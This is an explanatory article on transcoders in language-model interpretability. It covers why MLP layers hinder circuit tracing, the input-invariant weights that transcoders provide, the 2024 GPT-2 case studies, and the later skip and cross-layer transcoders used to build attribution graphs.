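# Transcoders and input-invariant circuit analysis through MLP layers

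## Early 2024: why MLP layers blocked circuit analysis, and how a transcoder gets through

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one layer of a language model in a form that people can read. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained network gets from its input to its output. A language model learns its procedures during training and stores them in its weights, a very large collection of numbers. To find out how the model recognises a surname, for example, a researcher has to recover the procedure from those weights. Researchers call such a procedure a circuit, meaning a small set of connected model parts that produces a given behaviour.

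Early circuit work often treated whole layers as the parts of a circuit, which is coarse because a single layer contributes to nearly everything a model does. By late 2023 researchers could find much finer parts, each ideally representing one concept, but they had no good way to trace how one part influenced another through an MLP layer. Several groups arrived at much the same solution within a few months. The fullest treatment came from Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda. Dunefsky's forum post *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (2024) appeared on April 30, and their joint paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), followed in June.

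### Streams, neurons and features

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The usual way of thinking about this stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Most of what follows depends on being able to separate that sum into its terms.

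Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP layer computes many weighted sums of the stream, passes each sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. Each sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, though many models use a smoother function.

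Many neurons are hard to use as the parts of a circuit because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesized cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) started from this hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

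If a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to look for them. An SAE is a network that takes in a model's activations at some point and rebuilds them using a small number of active units from a much larger set. These units are called features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many readable features from a one-layer transformer, and SAE features soon became the natural candidates for the parts of a circuit.

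### Thousands of switches in the way

An SAE finds features at one point in a model. Circuit analysis also requires the connections between features at different points, and these are hard to trace through an MLP layer. The difficulty arises even with a single neuron.

Suppose a neuron's output is ReLU(s − c), where s is the push it receives from an earlier feature and c is the push against it from everything else in the text. Input-times-gradient, a common measure of attribution, multiplies s by the rate at which the output changes as s changes. With s = 2 and c = 1, the neuron is on, the rate is 1, and the attribution is 2. (The output is only 1 because c contributes −1.) With s = 2 and c = 3, the neuron is off, so a small change in s has no effect and the attribution is 0. The earlier feature fired equally strongly in both cases, so its attribution can't be computed without knowing the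 rest of the text.

For an SAE feature the same thing happens thousands of times over, because its direction typically involves a great many neurons at once. Take a feature before the MLP layer and another one after it. By the chain rule, a small increase in the earlier feature changes the later feature's input at the rate

Σₖ aₖ · gₖ(x) · bₖ

where k runs over all the neurons in the layer, aₖ is the strength with which the earlier feature feeds neuron k, and bₖ is the strength with which neuron k feeds the later feature. Both of these come straight from the weights and never change. The middle factor gₖ(x) is the slope of neuron k at its present input, which for a ReLU neuron is either 1 or 0. Every new text x flips some of these switches, and there is no short description of which ones.

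A researcher can still choose one text and compute the rate for it, but the result applies only to that text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda illustrate this with Polish surnames. Suppose an analyst finds that in a certain sentence, an earlier feature for Polish surnames did much to activate a later feature. The analyst still doesn't know whether Polish surnames drive the later feature in general or did so only because of something else in the context, or what a feature for, say, English surnames would have done in the same place. Averaging over many sentences doesn't quite fix this, because the average mixes how the layer works with how often each kind of sentence appeared in the sample.

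Dunefsky and Chlenski already had some evidence of how much the switches vary from one text to the next, from a two-week project with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda. In *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), they replaced the MLP layer of a toy transformer with a linear approximation, its gradient at one token of one prompt, and traced SAE features back through it. One feature seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but the approximation pointed to a Hindi character that also activated it.

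For a feature in a two-layer model, they then took 48 inputs that ranged from weak to strong activation and measured the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 strongest inputs and 0.11 between the strong half and the weak half. So the linear approximation holds up fairly well across strong activations, but is close to useless for explaining why the feature stays silent elsewhere. These numbers come from one feature in a very small model and shouldn't carry much weight. In another case, however, the approximation also misled the researchers by suggesting that attention had no effect on a feature, when a direct intervention suggested that it did.

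MLP layers are harder to analyze for some features than for others. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, another early attempt, fitted connections between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer in the small model Pythia-70M, and found that a linear function could model a large fraction of the later features despite the nonlinearity in between. The nonlinearity is only a mild obstacle for those features, but a method for finding circuits has to handle the others as well.

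### Learning the layer instead of its output

The solution is to train a second network, a transcoder, to compute the MLP layer's output from its input using interpretable units, and to trace features through those units instead of the original neurons.

In 2023, Li, Marks and Mueller added a version of this to a code library for training SAEs, as an experimental option called "MLP stretchers". The resulting features looked decent, but they took it no further. In January 2024, Adly Templeton and three colleagues described the idea in "Predicting Future Activations", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which asks readers to treat its contents like remarks at a lab meeting. One of the several variants they tried predicts an MLP layer's final output from the residual stream before the layer. It produced interpretable features, though they could not say whether these were better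 or worse than an ordinary SAE's. They did see that it could help with circuit analysis, because the new network's input and output weights both connect directly to the residual stream, "with the nonlinearity sandwiched in between". In parallel work from May 2024, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) trained the same kind of network with the same kind of loss on GPT-2 Small, and also called it a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had heard the word secondhand and did not know who coined it.

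A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE. Both compute a list of feature activations z from an input vector x, and then an output vector from z:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

output = D z + b′

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and b′ are learned constants. Each feature has one row of E, its encoder vector, and one column of D, its decoder vector. The feature's strength is the dot product of its encoder vector with x, plus its constant, or zero if that sum is negative. The feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by this strength, to the output. The list z is much longer than x, and nearly all of its entries should be zero for any given token.

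Only the training target differs:

SAE loss: ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

transcoder loss: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas the SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. The first term of the transcoder's loss is the squared error between its output and the MLP layer's. The second term, an L1 penalty, sums the feature activations and so discourages having many features active at once. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

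This change helps when a researcher traces a circuit backwards through several layers. Suppose the trace leads from a late feature to an SAE feature in the output of an earlier MLP layer. That feature's encoder vector reads the layer's output, so the layer's neurons lie between it and everything earlier in the model, and the trace stops there. A transcoder feature's encoder vector reads the layer's input, while its decoder vector writes to the layer's output. The researcher can reach the feature through its decoder vector and continue from its encoder vector towards the model's input.

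### A weight that is the same for every input

Suppose now that transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, and take a feature j in a late layer. Before its ReLU, feature j computes

eⱼ · x + bⱼ

where eⱼ is its encoder vector, x is the residual stream at the current token, and bⱼ is its constant. The stream is a sum of the embedding, the attention outputs and the outputs of the earlier MLP layers. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each earlier layer makes its own separate contribution to feature j. Pick one earlier MLP layer. Its contribution is eⱼ · MLP(x′), where x′ is the stream as it stood at that layer. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP, and the output becomes a sum over the transcoder's features, each with its activation zᵢ and its decoder vector dᵢ. The contribution is then

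Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ) + a constant

and the share that belongs to earlier feature i is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but both vectors in the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ are fixed after training, so the dot product is an input-invariant weight from feature i to feature j. As long as feature j is firing, its ReLU passes changes through at a rate of 1, and the product above is exactly the input-times-gradient attribution, which depended on thousands of switches when it had to go through the original neurons.

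Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the later feature's encoder vector is (1, 0.5, 0). The weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 1.0, whether the input is a recipe, a court ruling or a page of code. The input only changes how strongly the earlier feature fires, so it contributes 3 when it fires at strength 3 and 0 when it is silent.

Only the weight is input-invariant. The text still determines whether the earlier feature fires and how strongly, so a large weight from a feature that seldom fires will seldom matter. Two features that never fire together can even have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice; later researchers call this interference. The text also determines whether the later feature fires. Suppose the earlier feature again contributes 3. If everything else in the stream, together with the later feature's constant,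 adds −1, the later feature fires at strength 2. If everything else adds −4, the total is −1 and the ReLU returns zero.

Transcoders still have a nonlinearity, much like the neuron's ReLU(s − c), but it now determines whether a feature fires. Ge and colleagues, who object to the nonlinearity in the MLP layer, accept this one because sparsity gives the transcoder units that people can interpret. The thresholds now apply to a few active features with recognisable meanings instead of thousands of neurons without them. They argue that if the main contributor to a later feature appears again in a different text, one can largely expect the later feature to fire again, unless something new suppresses it.

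The argument has to depend on the features being readable, because the algebra alone does not single out transcoders. Every neuron in the original model also has a fixed input vector and a fixed output vector, and the dot product between one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector is just as independent of the text. Those weights were hard to interpret because a single neuron can fire for unrelated things, like the one that fires for citations, HTTP requests and Korean.

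Two more things vary with the input. The first is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer, using a scale that differs from token to token. The exact contribution is therefore zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) divided by the current scale. With a scale of 2, the contribution of 3 above becomes 1.5. Every contribution to the same layer at the same token is divided by the same scale, so their ranking stays the same. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda estimate the scale and treat it as a constant. Their earlier *Case Studies* recommended the same for straight-line approximations, after mixed results. There, holding the scale fixed made the gradients much more consistent across prompts, but for one feature in a toy model it made the attributions stop working altogether.

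Attention varies more visibly with the input. The contributions described so far stay at a single token position, and they can reach another position only through an attention head. The head applies a fixed linear function to the stream at the earlier position and multiplies the result by an attention score, which the model computes afresh for each text. The linear part still gives fixed weights between features, but the score changes with the input. Ge and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small, where one feature fires on text inside square brackets, mainly because an earlier feature for the opening bracket drives it. On average, 84 per cent of that drive comes through a single attention head. The head attends strongly to the bracket at first and then less and less as the text runs on, so the bracket's contribution fades even though the weights stay the same.

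Circuit methods usually deal with this by running the model on one text and fixing its attention scores at the values from that run. Ge and colleagues describe their graphs as linear under that condition, but only for direct connections between features, because a longer route passes through the ReLU of every feature along the way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still fixes both the attention patterns and the normalisation for each input before computing the effects between features. The weight dᵢ · eⱼ can be computed without fixing these values, but it covers only the direct route between two features at the same position.

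The derivation replaced the MLP layer's output with the transcoder's, and the two are never quite equal. Their difference is another vector in the residual stream, which makes its own contribution to feature j and changes with every text. The training loss also compares only outputs, so a transcoder could match the layer closely on ordinary text and still compute its output by different steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists this problem of mechanistic faithfulness among the method's limitations. The weight of 1.0 in the example is a property of two transcoders, and it describes the language model only as far as they are faithful to it. Algebra can't establish how faithful they are, and the 2024 paper went on to test the method on three small models.

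## June 2024: how the method finds circuits, and what the tests showed

An input-invariant weight connects two features but doesn't show what either one means, and each transcoder in the 2024 study has tens of thousands of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* therefore adds methods for finding which words an early feature responds to, tracing influence from one token position to another, and searching for the few connections that matter on a given text.

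### From a feature back to the words

Since the residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a researcher can take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, the feature's de-embedding:

de-embedding of feature j = W_Eᵀ eⱼ

W_E is the model's embedding matrix, with one column per token, and eⱼ is the encoder vector. Each score measures how strongly a token's embedding would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda recognised these as pieces of European surnames, mainly Polish ones, and could label the feature without running the model on any text.

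The scores cover only the direct route from the embedding. That route explains most of what activates a feature in layer 0, the first layer, but a feature in layer 8 also receives the output of eight earlier MLP layers. For a later feature like this, the researchers find the layer-0 features with the largest input-invariant weights to it and read their de-embeddings.

Many contributions come from other positions in the text, through attention heads. If x is the stream at the earlier position and W_OV is the matrix of the head's fixed linear function, the head's contribution to feature j is its attention score times a dot product:

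score × (W_OVᵀ eⱼ) · x

The vector W_OVᵀ eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads, through this head, at the earlier position. As before, x then splits into separate contributions. Suppose a surname feature fires at strength 3 on the earlier token and its decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with W_OVᵀ eⱼ. The surname feature contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 if the attention score is 0.5, and 0.6 if the score is 0.1.

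The researchers can work out what information a head carried forward from a position, but not why it attended to that position, when they hold the attention scores fixed in the usual way.

To build a circuit, the method starts from a chosen feature and a token on which it fires, and searches backwards. It computes how much each earlier feature contributes to the chosen one, directly or through an attention head, and keeps the top N. It then does the same for each feature it kept, which gives up to N² longer paths, and again keeps only the top N paths. It repeats this until the paths reach a set length.

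Suppose N = 2 and the target feature receives 6 from feature A, 3 from feature B and 1 from feature C. The search drops C. A fires at strength 3 and has a weight of 2 to the target. Feature D accounts for 2 of A's 3 units, so the path from D through A contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Feature E accounts for 0.5 units, so its path through A contributes 1. B fires at strength 3 and has a weight of 1 to the target. Feature F accounts for 2.5 of B's 3 units, so the path from F through B contributes 2.5. The search keeps the paths from D and F and drops the one from E.

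Finally, the algorithm merges the surviving paths into one graph. A feature's score in the graph is the sum over all the paths that pass through it. The graph also has "error nodes" for the transcoders' inaccuracy, the constant terms and everything the search dropped. The search is greedy, so it never returns to a path it has dropped. If a feature fires because of many small contributions rather than a few large ones, most of its explanation ends up in the error nodes.

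### Transcoders against SAEs

The method would be of little use if transcoders approximated the MLP layers poorly, or if their features were harder to interpret than those of SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on two larger open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They used 60 million tokens of text and gave each network 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or about 24,600 for GPT-2 Small.

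They tested layer 8 in GPT-2 Small and layer 15 in the other two models. For each trained network, they measured L0 (the average number of features active per token) and the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) after replacing the MLP layer's output with the network's. Lower is better for both. Over 3.2 million tokens, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. The researchers had expected transcoders to do worse, because a transcoder has to learn the layer's computation as well as describe its output.

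The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and then used it for SAEs too. This favours transcoders in the comparison, and a better-tuned SAE might have performed as well. The researchers also reported single measurements without error bars.

Two months later, the result did not hold for another model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained transcoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that they raised the loss more than SAEs did at the same L0. The team, which included Nanda, suggested that the cause might be Gemma's different type of MLP layer, a different activation function in the transcoders, or other training details. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), however, reported that transcoders preserve more of a model's behaviour and have more interpretable features than SAEs. The 2024 advantage in loss therefore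 probably depends on the model and the training recipe. Even rough parity with SAEs would be enough to justify using transcoders, since they can also trace circuits.

To compare readability, one of the 2024 researchers rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The SAE was trained on the layer's input, which is also the transcoder's input. The rater saw the texts that activated each feature most strongly, in shuffled order, without knowing which network the feature came from.

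| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

Differences of three features in fifty could easily be chance. A clearer difference is that 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

Both tests examine one layer at a time, but a circuit passes through many. The April forum post reports that replacing all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with transcoders at once raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. With the first and last MLP layers left in place, the loss was 4.06. The post calls this decent fidelity, which seems generous for a tool meant to explain the original model. However, a researcher tracing a circuit reads the transcoders' activations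 from a run of the original model, so the errors don't accumulate in quite the same way.

### Guessing what a feature does

In the blind case studies, the researchers picked features at random from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 Small and tried to work out when each one fires without reading any text that activated it. They reasoned that reading the examples first would tempt them to look only for circuits that fitted the pattern they had already seen. They could compute activations and circuits on prompts, but the tokens stayed hidden, so they referred to prompts and tokens by number. They could also use anything that came from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

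*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes its study of feature 355 in the most detail. The feature fired at strength 11.91 on token 37 of prompt 5701, and the path search found contributions from that token and several earlier ones. At token 37, the main contributors were two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings consisted of semicolon variants. A layer-6 feature also contributed there, and its largest input-invariant weights from layer 0 came from the same two semicolon features.

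Token 36 contributed through attention heads, via a feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1967. Token 31 contributed through a feature for an opening bracket. Token 35 contributed through a layer-6 feature, which was harder to interpret because it was further from the embeddings. Its two strongest connections from layer 0 were a feature for Eastern European surnames ("kowski", "chenko") and one for English surnames ("Burnett", "Hawkins"). The hidden text therefore had an opening bracket, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon.

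The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, plus a feature for words like "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they then looked at the text that activated feature 355, the strongest examples were semicolons in citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in prompt 5701. According to the April post, the feature also fired more weakly on semicolons in other bracketed phrases, so the guess was too narrow.

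This study was less blind than its rules suggest, because layer-0 features mostly respond to single tokens. Anyone who knows which of these features are active on a prompt, and can read their de-embeddings, can reconstruct much of the prompt. The researchers recognized this problem and made most of their studies "restricted", which meant they could use the weights from layer-0 features but no information about layer-0 activations on particular prompts.

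| Feature | Study | Final guess | What it fires on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Blind | Semicolons in citations | As guessed | Success |
| 1447 | Restricted | The token "All" | As guessed | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | "Told" or "said" in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" opening a clause | As guessed | Success |
| 6414 | Restricted | Little pattern, sometimes Cyrillic | As guessed | Success |
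| 235 | Blind | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | Text like "with a total estimated…" | A local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

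That makes five successes, two near successes and two failures. Both failures came from the seven restricted studies, which are the harder test. The researchers graded their own results, but not always leniently. They counted feature 9030 as a failure even though they had identified one of the several sciences it responds to. Feature 6414 is an unusual success, since the correct answer was that it has hardly any meaning.

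The failure on feature 479 is more instructive. From the feature's connections, the researchers concluded that it responded to a phrase like "with a total estimated…". It turned out to respond to a kind of passage, which the April post describes as economic statistics. Such passages might well contain that phrase. The researchers' tools break a feature's input down into contributions from particular tokens, so a signal spread across a whole passage could look like a phrase when only the largest contributions are kept.

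The post also checks how well the weights alone predict which features matter in practice. For a feature in layer 5, the researchers ranked all layer-0 features by input-invariant weight and again by average contribution over a dataset. The two top tens shared six features. For a layer-8 feature and its connections from layer 2, the top tens shared only three features, and the top fifties only 14 per cent. The researchers considered the weights a decent guide, but they were a rather poor one for the second pair, and two pairs are too few to show which result is typical.

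Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) later automated much of this work in *Circuit Insights*. Their method, WeightLens, collects candidate tokens from a feature's de-embedding and from the earlier features with unusually large weights to it. It runs each candidate through the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. For features that respond to a token whatever the context, its descriptions match or beat those from standard methods, which have a second language model read activating examples. Describing features that depend on context still requires analyzing real inputs, so weights alone would not have been enough for features 355 and 479.

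### Predicting a later year

The other large experiment revisited a known behaviour of GPT-2 Small, which tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) had traced the comparison to MLP layers 9 to 11 and examined their neurons, but had not conclusively explained how those layers perform it. The standard score for the task is the total probability the model gives to later years minus the total it gives to the rest. The model scored 81.7 per cent in the 2023 study.

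Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda first ran their path search on a single prompt. It identified features in MLP layer 10 that received their input through attention head 1 of layer 9, in agreement with the earlier work. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. The layer-0 features most strongly connected to these through the attention head had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. The same was true when they used only the input-invariant part of the connections. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of GPT-2 Small's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

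They also computed how much each feature's decoder vector directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible year. Each of the three most variable features fires on starting years in a certain range, boosts the years after that range and suppresses the years before it. A few such features with different ranges can approximate a "greater than" comparison.

To compare this account with one based on neurons, the researchers took the 100 most variable transcoder features and the 100 most variable neurons in layer 10. They kept the top k of each, set the rest to zero, and measured the score for every k from 1 to 100. The transcoder features did better when k was below 24. A few of them recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

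The 24th feature, number 5315, then caused a sharp drop in performance. The researchers suggest this may be because it raises all the years by roughly the same amount. That can't be the whole explanation, since adding the same amount to every year's score leaves the odds between any two years unchanged. Without feature 5315, the transcoder did better but still fell short of the original model's full performance, and the researchers singled out the feature only after seeing the damage. The transcoder also had a larger pool to choose from, with about eight features for every neuron in the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) later revisited the comparison with neurons and found that many transcoder features were effectively individual neurons.

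### "He was caught"

The best evidence of what transcoders can get wrong comes from feature 235, the one for "caught". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports the feature's activation on two short sentences, first in the original model and then with transcoders replacing all earlier MLP layers.

| Text | Original model | Earlier MLP layers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
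| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

In the original model, the feature fires about 25 times as strongly on the first sentence as on the second, but after the replacement it fires less than twice as strongly. The feature's encoder vector is the same in both runs, so the difference must come from its input. Somewhere in the earlier MLP layers, GPT-2 Small computes a signal that distinguishes being caught from catching something, and the transcoders lose most of it. A circuit traced through them could explain why the feature fires on "caught" at all, but would largely miss why it barely fires when someone catches a ball. An average loss over millions of tokens does not reveal this kind of error.

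The researchers acknowledge that such errors may remove key information. They consider transcoders about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, as measured by loss, and leave open whether the two make errors in the same places. They also acknowledge that their method treats attention patterns as given. In the citation example, it can trace the bracket's contribution to the semicolon through a head, but the circuit doesn't account for why the head attends to the bracket, which is also part of the computation.

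Their last caveat is that the circuit results come from a few qualitative case studies and would be stronger with more systematic analysis. All of those studies used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. The April post raises the question of whether circuits in larger models would stay as readable or become much denser and messier.

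## 2025: cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The transcoders of 2024 lost some of each MLP layer's output, and in 2025 two groups changed the design to lose less. The smaller change came in January from three researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* adds a linear path that runs alongside the sparse features:

output = D · TopK(E x + b) + S x + b′

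S is a learned matrix that multiplies the layer's input directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features without an L1 penalty. The researchers call the result a skip transcoder. Near any given input, an MLP layer is approximately linear and can respond to changes in many independent directions. Without S, a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to changes in at most 32. The linear path through S can handle the other directions, so the features can be used for what a linear function can't do.

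In Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, patching in a skip transcoder raised the model's loss by 0.73 per cent, against 1.10 per cent for an SAE and 1.23 per cent for a plain transcoder. The researchers also had a language model judge, from a written description of a feature, which texts would activate that feature. Its judgements were right 80.9 per cent of the time for skip transcoders, 78.7 per cent for plain ones and 70.2 per cent for SAEs. Both kinds of transcoder therefore had features that were easier to describe than those of SAEs, but only the skip transcoder raised loss by less. Skip transcoders were no better than SAEs at avoiding absorption, in which a general feature (for words starting with L, say) fails to fire because a more specific one (for "lion") fires instead.

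The EleutherAI group ran no circuit experiments. In principle, the linear path does not prevent circuit analysis, because S is the same for every input. An earlier feature i can affect a later feature j through this path with weight eⱼ · S dᵢ, which is input-invariant, like the direct weight. However, the path has no features of its own to label.

### Features that write to many layers

Anthropic made the larger change in March. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, with input x_ℓ:

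a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The vector ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's estimate of the layer's MLP output, and features in that layer and all earlier layers can contribute to it. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training optimises all layers jointly, minimising the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty.

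This design shortens circuits because language models amplify the same signal at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal from an early layer fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced these with features in layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. On this prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT also gave shorter paths across a larger set of prompts.

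The CLT's shorter path may be wrong. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work this way, the CLT gives a tidier account of a computation that the model doesn't perform.

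In an 18-layer model, a CLT also has about nine times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Anthropic's team estimated that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. With equal compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as good on others.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

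A replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of every MLP layer. Anthropic's researchers built one for a small 18-layer research model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. With this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from a public text collection, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80 per cent confidence. This filter removes the easy tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, researchers can't rely on a replacement model that often predicts a different token to explain the original's prediction.

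The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. As in earlier circuit methods, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values for that prompt. They also add an error term at every layer and token position, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's output exactly, but this is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms supply whatever the features missed. The researchers compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

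An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to its output. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues describe the logic for building the graph as essentially that of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended to features that write to several layers. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

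A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads.

Suppose a feature in layer 4 fires at strength 3, and a target feature reads the residual stream at layer 7. By then the source feature has written to layers 4, 5 and 6, and the dot products of its three decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to a direct weight of 1.0. If routes through attention heads add 0.4, the total weight is 1.4 and the edge is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Ignoring normalisation, the direct weight is the same for every input, while the 0.4 holds only for this prompt's attention patterns. The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold.

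A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The 2024 path search dealt with this by keeping only the strongest few paths at each step. Anthropic's method first measures every node's influence over all paths. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence between any two nodes is

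B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. A feature that supplies half the input to a node that in turn supplies 40 per cent of the output's input has an influence of 0.2 by that route. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A feature that acts through many weak paths can survive this pruning, whereas the greedy search would have dropped it early.

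The pruned graph still needs a lot of manual work. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them by hand because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Such grouping is hard to avoid. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

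The error terms limit how much of an output a graph can explain. The researchers measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders 0.37. These scores, too, come from a single pair of example graphs. A second measure, completeness, is higher when more of the important nodes get most of their immediate inputs from features. Here the scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at every step, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four.

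### Testing a graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. In the "DAG" example, they reversed the sign of the features for one word, and the features for saying its first letter weakened. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72.

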